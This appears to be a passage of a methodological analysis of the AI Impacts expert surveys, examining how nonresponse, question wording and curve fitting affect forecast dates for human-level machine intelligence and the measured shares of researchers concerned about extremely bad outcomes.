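AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplied three points, each a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each person's points. A gamma curve is smooth, has two adjustable parameters and rises from 0 towards 100% over time. AI Impacts then averaged the curves of all 1,714 people, year by year. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047.

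The year 2047 is the year by which respondents' probabilities average 50%, not the date the median researcher gave. Adamczewski explains that the team couldn't simply average the years because some people answer "never" or give a number in the millions, and a few such answers would push the average out to almost any date. Averaging probabilities avoids this because no probability can exceed 100%.

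The height of the curve in any given year is an average, so the formula for the population share applies to it. Suppose the response rate is 15%, respondents gave an average probability of 50% by 2047, and nonrespondents would have given 40%. The population average is then 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 40, or 41.5%. With no assumption about nonrespondents, the population's curve could stay below 15% forever or already be above 85%, so the worst-case bounds on the date when it reaches 50% are now and never.

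Turning a gap in probability into a gap in years depends on how steeply the curve rises:

change in date ≈ (1 − *r*) × gap ÷ slope of the curve

According to Adamczewski's table, the original method puts HLMI at 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The curve rises by about 1.9 points a year before 2047 and by an average of only 0.5 points a year afterwards. If nonrespondents' probabilities are ten points lower than respondents' throughout this period, the population reaches 50% when the respondents' curve reaches 58.5%, which happens between 2052 and 2065 if the curve keeps flattening. If nonrespondents' probabilities are ten points higher, the population reaches 50% earlier, between 2040 and 2043. The same ten-point gap can therefore shift the date further when nonrespondents are more doubtful than respondents.

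The effect is much larger for "full automation of labor", the same forecast asked about occupations instead of tasks. That curve reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in about 2110 (Grace and colleagues give 2116) and 80% in 2843. It is so flat that a ten-point gap could push the 50% date back by 17 to about 200 years.

The date questions also lose more answers than the outcomes question. The team discarded answers whose probabilities fell over time, and answers that were incomplete or not numbers. This removed 1,356 of the 17,793 answers to the date questions in 2023, or 7.6%. If the HLMI question lost the same proportion, the missing answers could move the 50% figure for 2047 to between 46% and 54%. This matters less than unit nonresponse, but the range is about eight points wide, compared with under three for the headline share.

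Fitting the curves seems to matter less. Adamczewski shows that a gamma curve can't always pass through three given points and sometimes misses one badly, but he finds that using a more flexible curve hardly changes the average.

### Region, wording and nonresponse

The table compares what different corrections and assumptions do to the 2047 date.

| What changes | Year HLMI reaches 50% | Change |
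|---|---|---|
| Weighting by region of first degree | about 2046 | about 1 year earlier |
| Nonrespondents give 10 points more by each year | 2040 to 2043 | 4 to 7 years earlier |
| Nonrespondents give 10 points less by each year | 2052 to 2065 | 5 to 18 years later |
| Only the answers that started from fixed probabilities | 2040 | 7 years earlier |
| Only the answers that started from fixed years | 2057 | 10 years later |
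| Occupations instead of tasks | 2116 | 69 years later |

Weighting by region has a small effect on the HLMI date, even though opinion differs widely between regions. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Raising their weighted share from about 39% to about 46% brings the date forward by roughly nine months (7% of 11 years).

Other kinds of selection could instead make the published dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The dates would also be too early if people like Dreyfus, who think the whole question is misguided, did not respond. If one nonrespondent in ten would have given HLMI no chance in any year, and the others thought like the respondents,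 the average probability of HLMI by 2047 would be about 46%, and the 50% date would move to between 2049 and 2056.

The review also names framing effects as a limit of these surveys, and for dates they matter at least as much as nonresponse. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The software assigned the two versions at random, so nonresponse can't explain the difference. A perfect response rate wouldn't remove the difference, because the nonrespondents would presumably have been just as sensitive to the wording.

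The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger. Adamczewski treats them as two framings of one question and combines them, using medians instead of averages. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Combining them this way alone moves the 50% date by 26 years, more than a ten-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents would.

Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, so their answers can be checked without fitting a curve. On average, they gave HLMI a 35% chance within 20 years and a 55% chance within 40. If nonrespondents' answers averaged ten points lower, the population's 40-year average would be 46%, and it wouldn't reach even odds by 2063. That ten-point gap is modest compared with the variation among individual answers, since the middle 70% of answers to the 20-year question ran from 4% to 75%.

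### When selection cancels out of a trend

The headline share was 48% in 2022 and 38% in 2023. Selection may have inflated both figures, but the change between them can still be about right. Because selection multiplies the odds of being concerned by the response ratio λ, a constant λ cancels when the 2023 odds are divided by the 2022 odds:

(0.378 ÷ 0.622) ÷ (0.48 ÷ 0.52) = 0.66

The odds of being concerned fell by about a third among respondents. If the response ratio was constant, whatever its value, the odds fell by the same proportion among all the authors on the list. For selection to explain the whole fall, the response ratio would have had to fall by about a third, for example from 1.5 to 1.

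| Response ratio in 2022 | Response ratio in 2023 | True share in 2022 | True share in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48% | 38% | −10 points |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 38% | 29% | −9 points |
| 2 | 2 | 32% | 23% | −8 points |
| 1.5 | 1 | 38% | 38% | none |
| 1 | 1.5 | 48% | 29% | −19 points |

The fall is more than four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, even though the 2022 figure comes from only 559 answers. It is harder to say whether the response ratio changed, because the two waves differed in several ways.

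The move from two venues to six could explain the whole fall only if authors at the four new venues answered very differently. If the headline share among NeurIPS and ICML authors, who were 58% of those who opened the 2023 survey, had stayed at 48%, it would have to be about 24% among the others to bring the total down to 38%. Anyone with the respondents' venues could check this by calculating the headline share for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone.

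The response rate fell only from 17% to 15%, but the rate doesn't enter the formula, and this small fall doesn't indicate whether the ratio changed. If those who stopped responding were mainly less interested people, the ratio would have risen, and the true fall in concern would be larger than ten points.

The difference in drop-outs is more troubling. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, but in 2022 73% did (536 of 738). In 2022, 559 people answered the outcomes question, and the other 179 answered at least one other question but not this one. If everyone was due to receive the question, as in 2023, the 48% figure excludes 24% of the 2022 respondents. The equivalent share in 2023 was 3%.

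If none of the 179 were concerned, the 2022 share among everyone who started would be 36%, and there would have been no fall. If they were half as likely to be concerned as the people who stayed, the share would be 42%, and the fall would be four points instead of ten. The fall disappears only if no more than about 6% of the leavers were concerned, which seems too low for people who probably left because the survey was long. Still, Grace's argument that few people dropped out applies to the 2023 figure, and the trend also depends on the 2022 one.

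Average probabilities fell for extremely good outcomes as well as extremely bad ones, which also fits a change in who answered. If the only problem with the 2022 sample had been too many worried people, a better sample should have raised the average for good outcomes. A sample with fewer people who hold strong views of either kind would lower both averages, but so would a real move towards moderate opinions, and the published averages can't separate the two. Some of the ten-point fall is probably real, but a range of four to ten points is a fairer description than ten.

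### The 51% from December 2024

The combined share for the three extinction questions rose about four points, from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The best-known figures, 48% in 2022, 38% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, make concern appear to dip and then rise by 13 points, but the 38% is not the combined share for those three questions, so it is not comparable with the 51%.

Selection alone could easily produce a four-point rise. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.2, so the ratio of concerned people's response rate to everyone else's would only have had to rise by about a fifth. The response rate fell from about 14% to about 10% of all addresses between these waves. If both groups had answered at the same rate in 2023, but 11% of concerned people and 9% of others had answered in 2024, the whole increase would be an artefact.

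The change between 2023 and 2024 looks larger in the medians than in the means. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports, to 18.3% in 2024. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already answered 10% or more, so that share had to rise by only three percentage points to move the median from 5% to 10%.

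The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes, compared with 5% in both 2016 and 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 team had reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, while almost all of the 2022 questions were identical to those of 2016. The 2% is therefore only weak evidence that concern fell temporarily.

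### The arrival date across four waves

The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 wave, then 2060, 2047 and 2042 in later waves. Portfolio summarises this as a horizon that shrank from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the first and last waves.

If nonrespondents are the same number of points below respondents in every wave, both curves are too high by a similar amount, so selection bias also mostly cancels out of the change between them. A sensitivity analysis can then test how much that gap would have to change between waves to produce the observed movement by itself.

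The gap between respondents and nonrespondents would have to change a good deal to explain the median's move from 2060 to 2047. Respondents in 2022 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. Judging from the points that Adamczewski lists, the 2023 curve is between 56% and 74% by that year. If opinion across the whole list hadn't changed, the gap must have widened by 7 to 29 points in fourteen months. The lower end of that range is possible, but nothing in the invitation or the payment obviously explains it, and the public launch of ChatGPT between the two waves gave researchers a good reason to change their minds.

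The other differences between the waves don't explain much of the shift to earlier dates either. The 50% dates for authors at NeurIPS and ICML and for authors at the four new venues were only a quarter of a year apart. The effect of question wording should cancel out, because both waves assigned half of the respondents to each version. In 2023, even the version that produces later dates gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for the two versions combined in 2022. Forecasts of narrower abilities also shifted. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks, and the average change across all 32 was one year earlier.

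The five-year change in the median between the 2023 and 2024 waves is much less certain. The 2023 curve reached between 41% and 48% by 2042, so respondents' average probability for that year rose by only 2 to 9 points. A change of 3 to 10 points in the gap between respondents and nonrespondents would account for the whole rise. In the 2024 wave, response fell by more than a quarter, and the team discarded nearly a quarter of the replies because of mistaken invitations.

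The year with a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 wave, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. Between the 2016 and 2023 waves, this date moved two years later, while the 50% date moved 14 years earlier. A response ratio that simply favoured people who expect HLMI early would have moved both dates in the same direction.
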